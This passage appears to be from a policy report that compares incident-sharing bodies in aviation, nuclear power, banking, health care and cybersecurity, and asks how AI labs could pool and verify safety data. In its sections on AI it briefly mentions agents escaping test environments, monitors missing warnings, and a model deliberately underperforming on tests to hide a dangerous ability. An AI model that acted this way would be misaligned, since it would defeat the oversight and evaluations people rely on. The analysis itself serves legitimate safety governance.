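The national database has done much worse. A contractor removes identifying details from the data before sending it to the database. The contractor was ready to receive reports in 2012, but removing the details made the data less useful, and by 2017 it had still not released any to the database. The public website opened in 2019, 14 years after the law passed.

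The database also accepts only reports that use the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and forms. In the 2019 study, 42% of PSOs could not contribute because they neither used these forms nor converted their reports to them. Using the forms did not guarantee useful data. One PSO said that up to 80% of the events it received ended up in the category "other".

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that between 3 and 13 patient safety organizations (PSOs) contributed to the program's database each year from 2010 to 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports in 2022, while one PSO said it alone collects 500,000 a year. The study gives two main reasons for the low contributions. PSOs get little in return for converting their reports, because the database mostly returns broad trends that don't help a hospital fix anything. Hospitals also fear that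 the health department will punish them for what they report, although its agencies cannot see who submitted the data.

The inspector general suggested a federated design, in which each organization runs the same query on its own records and sends only the result. This could ease some fears about confidentiality. The inspector general also suggested that such queries would remove the need for the Common Formats. That seems too optimistic, because PSOs define preventable harm differently and the same query could count different things at each of them. The web page for HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* lists the recommendation to use newer technology as open, with an update expected in March 2027.

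### Cybersecurity: warnings about attackers

The proposed AI-ISAC would copy the threat-sharing centers (ISACs) that many American industries already have. The first followed a presidential directive in 1998. A company that notices an attack tells its industry's center, whose staff warn the other members, often without naming the company that reported it. Senders commonly attach a color code showing how widely the warning may be shared. Members get early notice of attacks that may hit them next, but there is little public data on how many attacks this prevents.

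The government's own system has a clearer record. In 2016 the cybersecurity agency CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes technical signs of an attack directly between computers. Companies, government agencies and ISACs can join. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing this information, and CISA needs a company's consent before naming it to other federal agencies.

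*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the number of participants fell 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators shared varied even more.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
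| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of these swings. A federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing in 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes this to unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one new member, a cybersecurity company that supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Anyone who looked only at the totals would miss the loss of many other members.

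The auditors blamed the fall in participation partly on poor recruitment. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organization did not know the service existed. But half the participants had already left by the end of 2021, so the pause cannot explain the whole decline.

The quality of the data may also have driven participants away. While membership was still growing, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made little progress in improving the information. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that participants did not always get what they needed to act on a threat. The companies that auditors interviewed in 2025 found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave feedback, and the most dissatisfied had probably left already.

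Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that federal agencies shared information through email, websites, meetings and other automated systems as well as AIS, and that sharing had improved overall in 2023 and 2024. AIS may therefore have declined partly because some participants found a better channel.

### How the bodies compare

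| Body | Who holds the data | What members see of one another | What protects contributors | What members gain | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Reports without names | Limits on FAA enforcement; destruction of originals | Safety warnings; waived penalties | Repairs of individual hazards |
| ASIAS | MITRE | Combined figures | Data agreements; a joint board | Comparison with other operators | Hard to separate from earlier programs |
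| INPO | INPO | Evaluations of named plants | Secrecy from the public | Expert review of their plants | Great improvement after 1979, with several possible causes |
| ORX | ORX | Anonymous losses | Anonymity; Swiss confidentiality law | Data for estimating rare losses | Growing membership, but no measured fall in losses |
| PSOs | Each PSO, plus a national database | Confidential discussions; combined figures | Legal privilege | Analysis and advice | Favorable surveys, but little change in national harm rates |
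| ISACs | Each center | Warnings, often without the source | Membership rules; liability protection | Early notice of attacks | Few public measurements |
| AIS | CISA | Technical signs of attacks | Liability protection; control over identity | A free data feed | Participation down 65% from 2020 to 2024 |

Much of these operators' work requires data they can read. NASA's analysts phone reporters and recognize when several people have described the same event, and INPO's inspectors walk around the plant. Secure aggregation can't replace this work. But it could probably produce many of the benchmarks that ASIAS and ORX give their members, since these are mostly averages and distributions.

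### Do the usual explanations of success hold up?

Shared fate explains INPO's success well, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing to last. One bank's fraud losses rarely hurt another bank, yet ORX has grown for more than twenty years. Most participants left AIS even though they face many of the same attackers.

A neutral operator seems to have mattered in aviation, where crews would not report to the agency that could punish them. But companies have kept giving sensitive data to INPO and ORX, which are industry bodies. The health department put a contractor between hospitals and its own agencies, and many hospitals still don't trust the database. Contributors' beliefs about what will happen to their data probably matter more than whether the operator is formally neutral.

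Legal immunity has a mixed record. AIS lost almost two-thirds of its participants from 2020 to 2024, while the liability protections for sharing cyber threat information were fully in force. Those protections expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. The current extension lasts until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

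If immunity were the main reason companies share, this uncertainty should have reduced sharing a lot. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he has not seen much change, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. The uncertainty is also a weak test of immunity's importance, because short renewals have kept the protections in place most of the time.

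Immunity may have worked better for ASRS because its terms are clearer. A pilot knows which agency might impose a penalty, what conditions the waiver has, and how to prove the report arrived on time. Hospitals have broader protection but cannot be sure how a state court will interpret it. In the 2019 study, almost three-quarters of the hospitals that did not work with a PSO gave this kind of uncertainty as a reason.

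Regulators can encourage or discourage information sharing. The FAA's power to suspend licenses makes a waiver valuable, and Basel II gave banks a use for each other's loss data. In health care, fear of the regulator keeps hospitals away from the national database. The difference seems to be that the FAA and the bank regulators gave people a reason to contribute without demanding to know who had reported what, whereas hospitals suspect that the health department will check.

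The cases better fit the explanation that contributors keep sharing when they get something specific in return. Airlines and banks get a comparison with their peers, utilities get an expert review, and a pilot may keep a license. Hospitals value the advice from their own PSO, but the national database sends back general trends. AIS sent out millions of indicators, but some participants could not act on them. Seven bodies are too few to prove this explanation, and the benefits may partly result from participation, since a pool with more members can offer better comparisons.

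### What carries over to AI labs?

A disaster caused by one AI lab's model could bring strict laws for all labs, but it could also send that lab's customers to its rivals. When the utilities founded INPO, most served separate regions, so they could not take customers from a plant with a bad rating. Airlines compete, but they seldom advertise how few terrain warnings they get. A lab's evaluation results describe the product it sells, so six lab chief executives would find it much harder to read out their scores to one another.

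Labs could start by sharing failures that reveal less about their products, such as an agent getting out of its test environment or a monitoring system missing a warning. Like a bank's operational losses, these failures concern how a company runs its business more than how good its product is.

Anonymity is harder to preserve among a few labs than among many banks. A loss reported to ORX could have come from any of more than 80 banks. If six labs share anonymous incident reports, each lab knows that a report it did not write came from one of the other five, and details such as the tools or type of model involved may reveal which one. Removing these details makes the reports less useful, as happened with the national hospital database even though it had far more contributors.

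A small pool is also fragile. AIS lost more than 90% of its volume in the year that one agency stopped sharing, and three PSOs had supplied 87% of the hospital database's records by 2019. If one of six labs contributes most of the data, it can ruin the pool by leaving, or win concessions by threatening to leave. An operator should therefore publish how many members contribute and how unevenly, along with the total amount of data.

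The American reporting mandate of October 2026 specified no penalties, so the government cannot offer labs a waiver like the FAA's and has little else to offer in exchange for candor. If it adds penalties later, it could reduce them for labs that promptly report honest mistakes. The lack of reports to the FAA in 1975 suggests that the agency imposing the penalties should not also collect the confidential reports.

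Regulators could also copy Basel II's approach to banks by requiring labs to estimate how often their models fail in rare but serious ways, and to support the estimate with data from outside the company. Labs would then need a pool to make their own estimates, and the regulator could check those estimates without seeing every member's records.

ASRS may be easier to copy than ORX or INPO because its reports come from individuals. The few leading labs employ thousands of people, so an engineer who reports a near miss to an independent body would be hard to identify, even if the report makes it obvious which lab is involved. The lab would have much less protection and might try to stop its staff from reporting, unless the law protected them or the lab had agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

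## Why do members withhold or distort what they contribute?

Members withhold information when the disadvantages of reporting it outweigh the benefits to them, even if the group would gain. Letting only contributors see the results can encourage members to report, but it can also fill the pool with worthless reports.

### A reporting game

Suppose a pool has six members, each with one incident it could report. A member that reports loses 3 units in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and each of the six members, including the one reporting, gains 1 unit. Each report therefore gains the group 6 − 3 = 3, but its author loses 2 overall, whatever the other five do. So all six keep quiet and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 if all had reported.

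Now suppose only contributors get access. If the other five contribute, a member that joins them gets 6 − 3 = 3, and one that stays out gets 0. With *k* other contributors, a member gains *k* + 1 − 3 by contributing, so it is better off only if at least three others contribute. A new pool can easily get stuck below that number. SCRAM had this problem when companies wanted to see its first results before contributing anything.

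Members can also get around the access rule by submitting an empty report, such as a form describing a trivial fault that everyone already knew about. A member who does this gives up nothing and gains access to the other five reports, so an empty report yields 5, while an honest one yields 3. If all six members do this, the pool receives six empty reports and nobody learns anything.

The exact numbers don't matter much. A member does better to submit an empty report whenever the drawbacks of submitting a real one outweigh the benefits to that member and the pool can't tell the two apart. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates can overwhelm participants with "low-value noise", and an access rule could easily do the same.

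### What the economic models add

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows that firms may withhold information even when sharing it has no direct cost. In its model, two firms each decide how much to spend on computer security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending.

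Suppose two firms would each spend 100 on their own. If both pass on half of what they learn, each needs to spend only about 67, because it receives another 33 from its partner. Both are as well protected as before, at two-thirds of the cost. But if firm A stops sharing, firm B must spend 100 again. B still passes on half of what it learns, so A needs to spend only 50. B has the same incentive to stop sharing, and when the firms can choose freely, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything and both spend 100.

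Even when sharing is enforced, a firm that receives others' information may cut its own security spending so much that it becomes less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although the firm saves more than the extra risk costs it. A lab that receives its rivals' findings might likewise do less testing of its own.

To isolate free-riding, Gordon and colleagues assumed that a firm neither gains nor loses when the other is breached. They point out that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has another reason to withhold information. Their model also treats security knowledge as something a firm buys. This fits attack samples and safety research fairly well, but a lab doesn't buy its incidents, so the model is less informative about whether it would report them.

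Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers who care about security. Two firms sell competing products. When firm A shares what it knows, customers trust firm B's product more, so B can raise its price. A can then raise its price too without losing as many customers. But A's reports might leak and frighten its customers away. The firms balance these effects and share some of their information, but never all of it.

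In this model, firms share more when they are large and when their products are close substitutes, because firms with similar products gain the most from avoiding a price war. Both conditions seem to fit the leading AI labs. But the result assumes that sharing increases demand for the partner's product. If news of the exchange mainly reminded people how often AI fails, it could reduce that demand, and then neither firm would share anything. Part of the benefit to firms comes from higher prices, which customers and competition authorities would not welcome.

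Leaks were a realistic risk. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security problems. Next Generation claimed that CERT had shared the company's reports of software flaws with third parties, including potential competitors.

The firms cannot lie in either model. Ziv (1993), whose work Gordon and colleagues summarize, studied two competitors that tell each other their production costs but cannot check each other's claims. Each wants to seem more efficient than it is, because a rival that expects strong competition will produce less.

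For example, suppose that the market price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and that each unit costs either firm 40 to make. If both firms know this, each produces 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400. Now suppose that firm A claims a cost of 10 and firm B believes it. B expects A to produce more, so it cuts its output to 10. Given its true cost, A then does best by producing 25. The price rises to 65, A earns 625 and B earns 250.

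A sensible rival would expect this and ignore the claim. Honest firms then can't get rivals to believe them, and the exchange becomes useless even though both would gain from truthful sharing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, found that this depends partly on the market. They identified conditions under which claims that nobody can check carry no information, and showed that some communication may be possible when those conditions fail.

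A lab has a similar motive to understate its failure rate if a low rate would impress customers or discourage a rival. The motive is weaker when nobody can trace the figure to the lab, because the liar in Ziv's model gains from its rival knowing who made the claim.

### Five ways to distort a contribution

A member can mislead a pool without inventing anything. Take a lab that had nine incidents last quarter:

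- *Silence.* It reports five and leaves out four.
- *Delay.* It reports all nine, but only after it has launched its next product. The total is eventually right, but the warning comes too late for anyone else to use.
- *Reclassification.* It records four of the incidents as near misses or user errors.
- *Selection.* It also runs the pool's safety test ten times and submits the best result.
- *False figures.* It had nine incidents and enters two.

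Reclassification and selection may be the most tempting to a company with careful lawyers, because it can defend every statement it makes. An auditor who confirmed that the submitted test took place would find nothing wrong.

Members can also have good reasons for delay. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reports are premature and unreliable when deadlines leave no time to find the cause of an incident. The Forum's members have a stake in this because they would have to meet the deadlines, but the point is reasonable. A pool could ask for a brief notice first and the full explanation later, which would make it harder for members to claim they are investigating when they are delaying for commercial reasons.

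Selective reporting can badly bias a pooled failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is 5% and each test has 1,000 runs, the lowest rate among ten tests will average about 3.9% through luck alone. If all six members submit only their best of ten tests, the pooled rate will also be about 3.9%, based on 6,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 4.4%. The true rate is well outside that interval, so pooling makes members more confident in a wrong estimate.

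### Hospitals: harm that nobody recorded

Health care offers unusually good evidence of silence and reclassification because investigators can compare what an institution reported with its patients' medical and billing records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared harmful events already identified among Medicare patients with the hospitals' incident reports. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events.

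Most of the gap arose because staff did not see events as something to report, rather than because they hid known incidents. These unrecognized events made up 61% of all events. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but did not in that case. Better incentives might have helped with the second group, but the first needed a clearer definition of harm.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients who left the hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harmful events, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

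The later study counted harm detected in other ways as well as through staff reports, and hospitals had found most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The higher figure therefore does not show that staff had become more than twice as willing to report. Definitions were still a problem, since staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals were also no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones, so a pool that asked only for serious incidents would not necessarily get more complete data.

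HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only 12 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, but they reported only five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 so that others could learn from them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a legal duty to report does not guarantee reports.

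### Nursing homes: the best scores were the least reliable

American nursing homes must report residents' serious falls, and the government publishes each home's fall rate to help families choose. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared these reports with hospital bills and found that, over one year, homes failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put residents in the hospital with major injuries. An earlier HHS OIG report, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, found that agencies caring for people at home left out 55% of such falls.

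Homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about one-third at the homes with the highest rates. One five-star home had reported only 3 of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%. A family that chose the home with the lowest rate might therefore have picked the one that reported its falls least completely.

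The inspector general did not determine why homes failed to report falls. The pattern looks like deliberate cheating, but some of the evidence suggests otherwise. A careless home would also have a low published rate, because its unreported falls would not be counted. The star ratings use only the fall rate for long-stay residents, so a home trying to protect its stars would be expected to hide those falls first. But homes failed to report a smaller share of falls among long-stay residents (27%) than among short-stay residents (54%). Staff may know long-stay residents better and keep more complete records on them.

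Dishonest and careless reporting have much the same effect on a pool. A member that reports few incidents may be safe, or it may be bad at finding or recording them, and the pool can't tell which from the count alone. If the pool praises the members that report the fewest incidents, it could reward poor record-keeping and embarrass the members that looked hardest for problems.

### AI labs: choosing the best score

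Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people to compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and then choose which to make public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4.

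Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model seemed to be shown to voters less often than rivals' models.

Arena's operators replied in *Our Response* that all providers may test several versions, and that the bias from choosing the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

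A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested that a company could gain about 100 points by testing many versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal that appears to come from the operators, puts the gain at about a tenth of that. It argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary.

A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for identical versions. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck gives a score a standard deviation of about 8 points. The luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 16 points too high, and another 2,000 votes would cut that error in half. A gain of 100 points is plausible only if voters like some versions much more than others. The winner would then really be more popular, but the public still wouldn't learn how the other 26 versions did.

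The winning model may also differ from the one people can use. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customized model, optimized to please human voters. Willison thought the operators' first reply to the study avoided the study's most interesting point, that a company could quietly drop its bad scores.

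Repeated testing also gives the company training data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A lab that repeatedly takes a pool's safety test could similarly train its model to pass without making it much safer.

Hiding the questions would prevent some of this, but labs could still choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite the 27 versions as a reason to distrust published scores, but their double-blind method alone would let a lab take 27 tests and publish one result, unless someone else counted the tests.

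### LIBOR: false figures in a trimmed average

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) pooled numbers from rival banks, many of them false. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The average set the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

Banks had two reasons to submit false estimates for LIBOR. Their traders held contracts that gained or lost money when the rate moved, so some of them asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to push it up or down. The second reason arose during the financial crisis of 2007–08. Each bank's estimate was published under its name, and a high one suggested that other lenders thought the bank might fail, so managers at Barclays told staff to submit lower figures. In 2012, Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450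 million in penalties for both kinds of false submission, and several other banks later paid more.

The designers of LIBOR expected some bad figures, so they used a trimmed average to limit the influence of any bad figures. With a panel of 16 banks, the calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

To see why this failed, suppose the 16 honest estimates run from 2.00% to 2.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. LIBOR is the average of the middle eight, 2.04% to 2.11%, which is 2.075%. Now suppose the bank that should have submitted 2.10% submits 1.90%. The calculation discards that figure as one of the four lowest, but 2.03% is no longer among those four, so it replaces 2.10% in the average. LIBOR falls to about 2.066%.

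That fall is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but over three months it is worth about $219,000 on a $10 billion contract. An ordinary average of all 16 estimates would have fallen by 0.0125 points, so trimming removed only 30% of the effect. Trimming works much better against absurd figures. If the bank had submitted 0%, the ordinary average would have fallen by 0.13 points, while the trimmed average would have fallen by the same amount as before.

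Trimming works even less well when banks collude. If the four banks with honest estimates from 2.08% to 2.11% all submit 1.90%, LIBOR falls to 2.035%, and the gain on the same contract is $1 million. Regulators found that traders at UBS had tried to influence other banks' submissions, sometimes through brokers. When most of the panel wants to look healthy, as in the crisis, the middle estimates are also too low, and no way of trimming can recover the true rate.

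A deeper problem was that the banks on the panel were often guessing. During the crisis they hardly lent to one another for longer periods, so there were few loans to compare with an estimate. The dollar panel made its last submissions in June 2023. The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, so anyone who wants to move it has to make real trades at bad prices.

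But SOFR, unlike LIBOR, measures the cost of borrowing overnight against very safe collateral, so it contains little information about how much risk lenders see in the banks. A safety pool may face a similar choice. Software can count how often a model crashed or a filter blocked its output, and those counts are hard to fake. But whether an agent nearly caused harm is a matter of judgment, so a pool that accepts only automatic counts would leave out many near misses.

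### Does secrecy make members more honest?

Keeping contributions secret removes one reason to lie, the fear of looking bad, but it also makes lies much harder to catch. LIBOR shows both effects. Each bank's estimate of its borrowing costs was published, which gave banks a reason to understate those costs and look healthier than they were. A British government review in 2012 therefore recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's figures, and the panel adopted the delay the next year. But publication had also helped outsiders spot the problem. In 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* compared the estimates with the cost of insuring each bank's debt and reported that several banks' estimates looked too low. If the banks had used secure aggregation, the newspaper could have questioned only the average.

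It is hard to say how much the delay improved honesty, because Britain made manipulating LIBOR a crime at about the same time and a new company began running it soon afterwards.

In the reporting game, a member of an open pool with an access rule gets 3 from an honest report and 5 from an empty one. If the other members would recognize an empty report half the time and refuse its author access, it would yield only 2.5 on average, and honesty would be the better choice. Now suppose the pool hides all reports, which lowers the burden of an honest one from 3 to 2 but makes empty ones impossible to detect. An honest report then yields 4 and an empty one yields 5, so members still do better by submitting an empty one. Secrecy alone makes honesty the better choice only if it lowers the burden below 1, the report's value to its author. That might happen if a lab worries almost entirely about exposure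 and has already written the report for its own use.

Secrecy also makes it harder for members to police one another over time. Suppose the six play the open game every year, without an access rule, and agree to stop reporting forever if anyone withholds. A member that withholds gains 5 this year and nothing afterwards, while an honest member gains 3 every year. Honesty is better for any member that values next year's gains at least 40% as much as this year's. But the threat works only if the others notice the withholding. If a hidden pool's total falls from six reports to five, one member may be cheating, or it may have had nothing to report that year.

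A member that lies to a hidden pool can still work out the correct answer, so it ends up knowing more than its partners. In the earlier example, labs A, B and C had 4, 0 and 9 incidents. If C enters 0, the announced total is 4. C adds its own 9 and knows that the real total is 13, while A and B believe that the three labs together had only 4.

C's gain from lying depends on who acts on the total. If nobody outside the pool sees the total, C gains little beyond avoiding the risk that A and B will work out its real figure. If a regulator uses the total to decide whether the industry needs stricter rules, all three labs gain from a low number, so their rivalry no longer helps keep them honest. Most of the LIBOR banks similarly wanted to look healthy in 2008.

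A pool can keep members' records from rivals without keeping them from everyone, though. The inspector general found the missing falls by matching individual residents' records, which competing nursing homes never needed to see. If a pool let an independent checker examine some members' records, it could keep much of the protection that makes labs willing to join, and members thinking of lying would again have to worry about being caught.

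## How can a pool check contributions it cannot see?

Secure aggregation guarantees that a total is the correct sum of the figures members entered, but not that those figures were true. When lab C enters 0 instead of 9, the protocol correctly adds 4, 0 and 0. Cryptography can reject an impossible figure, but to catch a plausible lie, someone outside the member organization has to examine its records, run the test or have other evidence.

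### Proving that a hidden figure is possible

One member can ruin a basic secure total by entering an absurdly large number. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a way to prevent this. Each member splits its figure into secret shares for a small group of servers and adds a proof that the figure obeys an agreed rule. The servers can check the proof without learning the figure.

Suppose the rule is that a count must be a whole number from 0 to 15. Lab C writes its 9 as four binary digits, 1001, and sends shares of the digits along with shares of the figure. The servers then check two conditions:

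- The digits add up to the figure: 8×1 + 4×0 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 9. The servers can confirm this from their shares because it involves only addition and multiplication by known numbers.
- Each digit *d* is 0 or 1. This is true exactly when *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0.

Four binary digits can't represent 1,000, so a lab that enters 1,000 must break one of these conditions.

The second condition requires multiplying hidden numbers, which normally takes many messages. In Prio, the member does the multiplications itself and proves that it did them correctly. It fits one polynomial, *f*, through the left-hand numbers and another, *g*, through the right-hand numbers, and sends the servers shares of their product, *h*. The servers pick a random point and test whether *f* × *g* = *h* there. If any multiplication is wrong, *f* × *g* and *h* are different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points. With *M*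 multiplications and *p* possible points, a cheating member escapes detection with probability at most (2*M* + 1)/*p*, which is practically zero for four multiplications and 2^128 points.

In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues thought range proofs were too demanding, but their protocol had a single operator. Prio's proofs take less computation because several servers share the work of checking them. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data without privacy protection, while a system with older proofs was 267 times slower.

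The rules can cover more than size. A lab could prove that it reported no more failures than runs. If the pool calculates a standard deviation from hidden rates, it needs each lab's rate and the square of that rate, and the lab could prove that the second number is the square of the first. A range proof can also enforce the limit on each member's contribution that differential privacy depends on.

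None of this stops lab C from entering 2 instead of 9. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h but can still misreport its actual speed. *Distributed HDMM* describes two later input validation methods as guaranteeing correct inputs, which is true only if "correct" means "in a permitted form".

The pool also has to guard against dishonest servers. Prio keeps figures secret if at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a reliable result only if all of them are. A dishonest server can make the others reject a valid entry, so a lab that ran one could shut out a rival's figure. Later systems make different compromises. *TAPAS* (2026) uses two servers and has each member prove that it encrypted its input properly and kept within the limit. *Armadillo* needs only one server, and points out that two earlier single-server systems claimed,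 without a formal proof, to protect members from a malicious server.

### Locking in a figure for a later audit

A commitment lets a member lock in its records without showing them. The member adds a long random number to the records and publishes a hash of the two together, the same kind of fingerprint that enclaves use. If an auditor later asks to see the records, the member hands over both, and the auditor recalculates the hash, which would be different if even one entry had changed. Without the random number, a rival could work out a count between 0 and 100 by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matched.

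The pool should choose whom to audit only after every member has committed to its count, or members could lie whenever they didn't expect an audit. The commitment should also cover the incident log, because otherwise the audit would show only that the lab hadn't changed its count since committing to it.

Audits can deter lying even when they are rare, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a lie gains a member 10 units and the auditor checks one report in 20. The expected penalty is a twentieth of the full one, so the full penalty must exceed 10 × 20 = 200. If the auditor recognizes only half of the lies in the reports it checks, the penalty must exceed 400. In general, lying doesn't pay if

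penalty > gain / (share of reports audited × chance of detection).

Six labs that each report quarterly would produce 24 reports a year, of which the auditor would examine about one. A lab that lied in every report would have a 36% chance of going undetected for five years, even if audits always detected lies.

Expelling a liar is the easiest penalty to impose, but it may be too weak. In the earlier reporting game, an honest member gains 3 a year and one that submits an empty report gains 5. If a member values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, its future in the pool is worth 27. A one-in-20 chance of expulsion is therefore an expected loss of 1.35, which is less than the extra 2 from cheating. Auditing one report in ten raises the expected loss to 2.7, which is enough to deter cheating. The pool could instead ask members for a deposit that they lose if an auditor catches them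 cheating.

Some practical evidence supports random checks. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) discusses a system Wright had helped to develop, in which students graded one another's essays and a teaching assistant regraded some of them. Students earned a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those and a fixed reward on the rest. The system worked well in a large class over three years, though a lab has much more to gain from a false report than a student does.

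Audits are weakest when the member never recorded the event. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals with staff incident reports, two kinds of complaint and legal claims. Reviewers found 498 harmful events in the patient records. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any of the four reporting systems. Staff had reported just 10, so an auditor who read only the incident reports would have missed the other 488.

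AI auditors should look at the logs of what a system did, as well as the lab's list of incidents. But reading logs at random is a poor way to find rare failures. If a lab has 50,000 runs and hides five failures among them, an auditor who reads 1,000 random runs has only about a 10% chance of finding any. The auditor would do better to start with runs that triggered an alarm or led to a complaint.

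### Letting somebody else do the measuring

To prevent members from entering false scores, a pool can have an independent evaluator run the same test on every lab's model, or have a secure enclave run it and sign the result. A lab could still cheat by submitting a more cautious model than the one it sells, or by running the test many times and using the best result.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for detecting whether a model has been swapped after testing. An enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, test program and questions. It publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log, and stops if it doesn't. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the tested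 model.

A pool could also use such a log to count tests. If each test produced an entry without the score, a lab that tried 27 versions would leave 27 entries.

The customer's check works only if the lab also serves its product from enclaves. The prototype was far too slow for that, producing 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It was slow mainly because it ran on general-purpose processors, so GPU enclaves like the one in the Gemini test should remove most of the slowdown.

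Memory limits forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a compressed model. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An enclave can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike. A hash can't reveal whether a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

Independent measurement largely removes self-reporting from evaluations, because an outsider can rerun the tests. It helps much less with past incidents, which an outsider can't reproduce.

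### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A second source can show roughly how many incidents never reached the pool. Suppose the pool holds 40 incidents, an outside source, such as an insurer, finds 30, and 12 are in both. The pool caught 12 of the outside source's 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are in neither. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists developed it to count wild animals. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

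The estimate is rough because there are only 30 outside incidents to compare. The 95% confidence interval for the pool's share is about 25% to 58%, which implies a total of about 70 to 160.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested the method on deaths at work in Norway. From 2000 to 2003, the labor inspectorate recorded 171 deaths and the national death register recorded 141, with 98 in both. The formula estimates a total of 246, and the researchers found the same number when they combined four registers. The exact match was partly luck, since replacing the death register with compensation records gave an estimate of 265. The four registers together may also have missed some deaths, so 246 is a minimum. The inspectorate therefore missed at least 30% of the deaths, although employers were legally required to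 report them.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more or less likely to be in the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, explains that the estimate is too low when cases in one source are more likely to be in the other, because the overlap is then too large, and too high when they are less likely to be.

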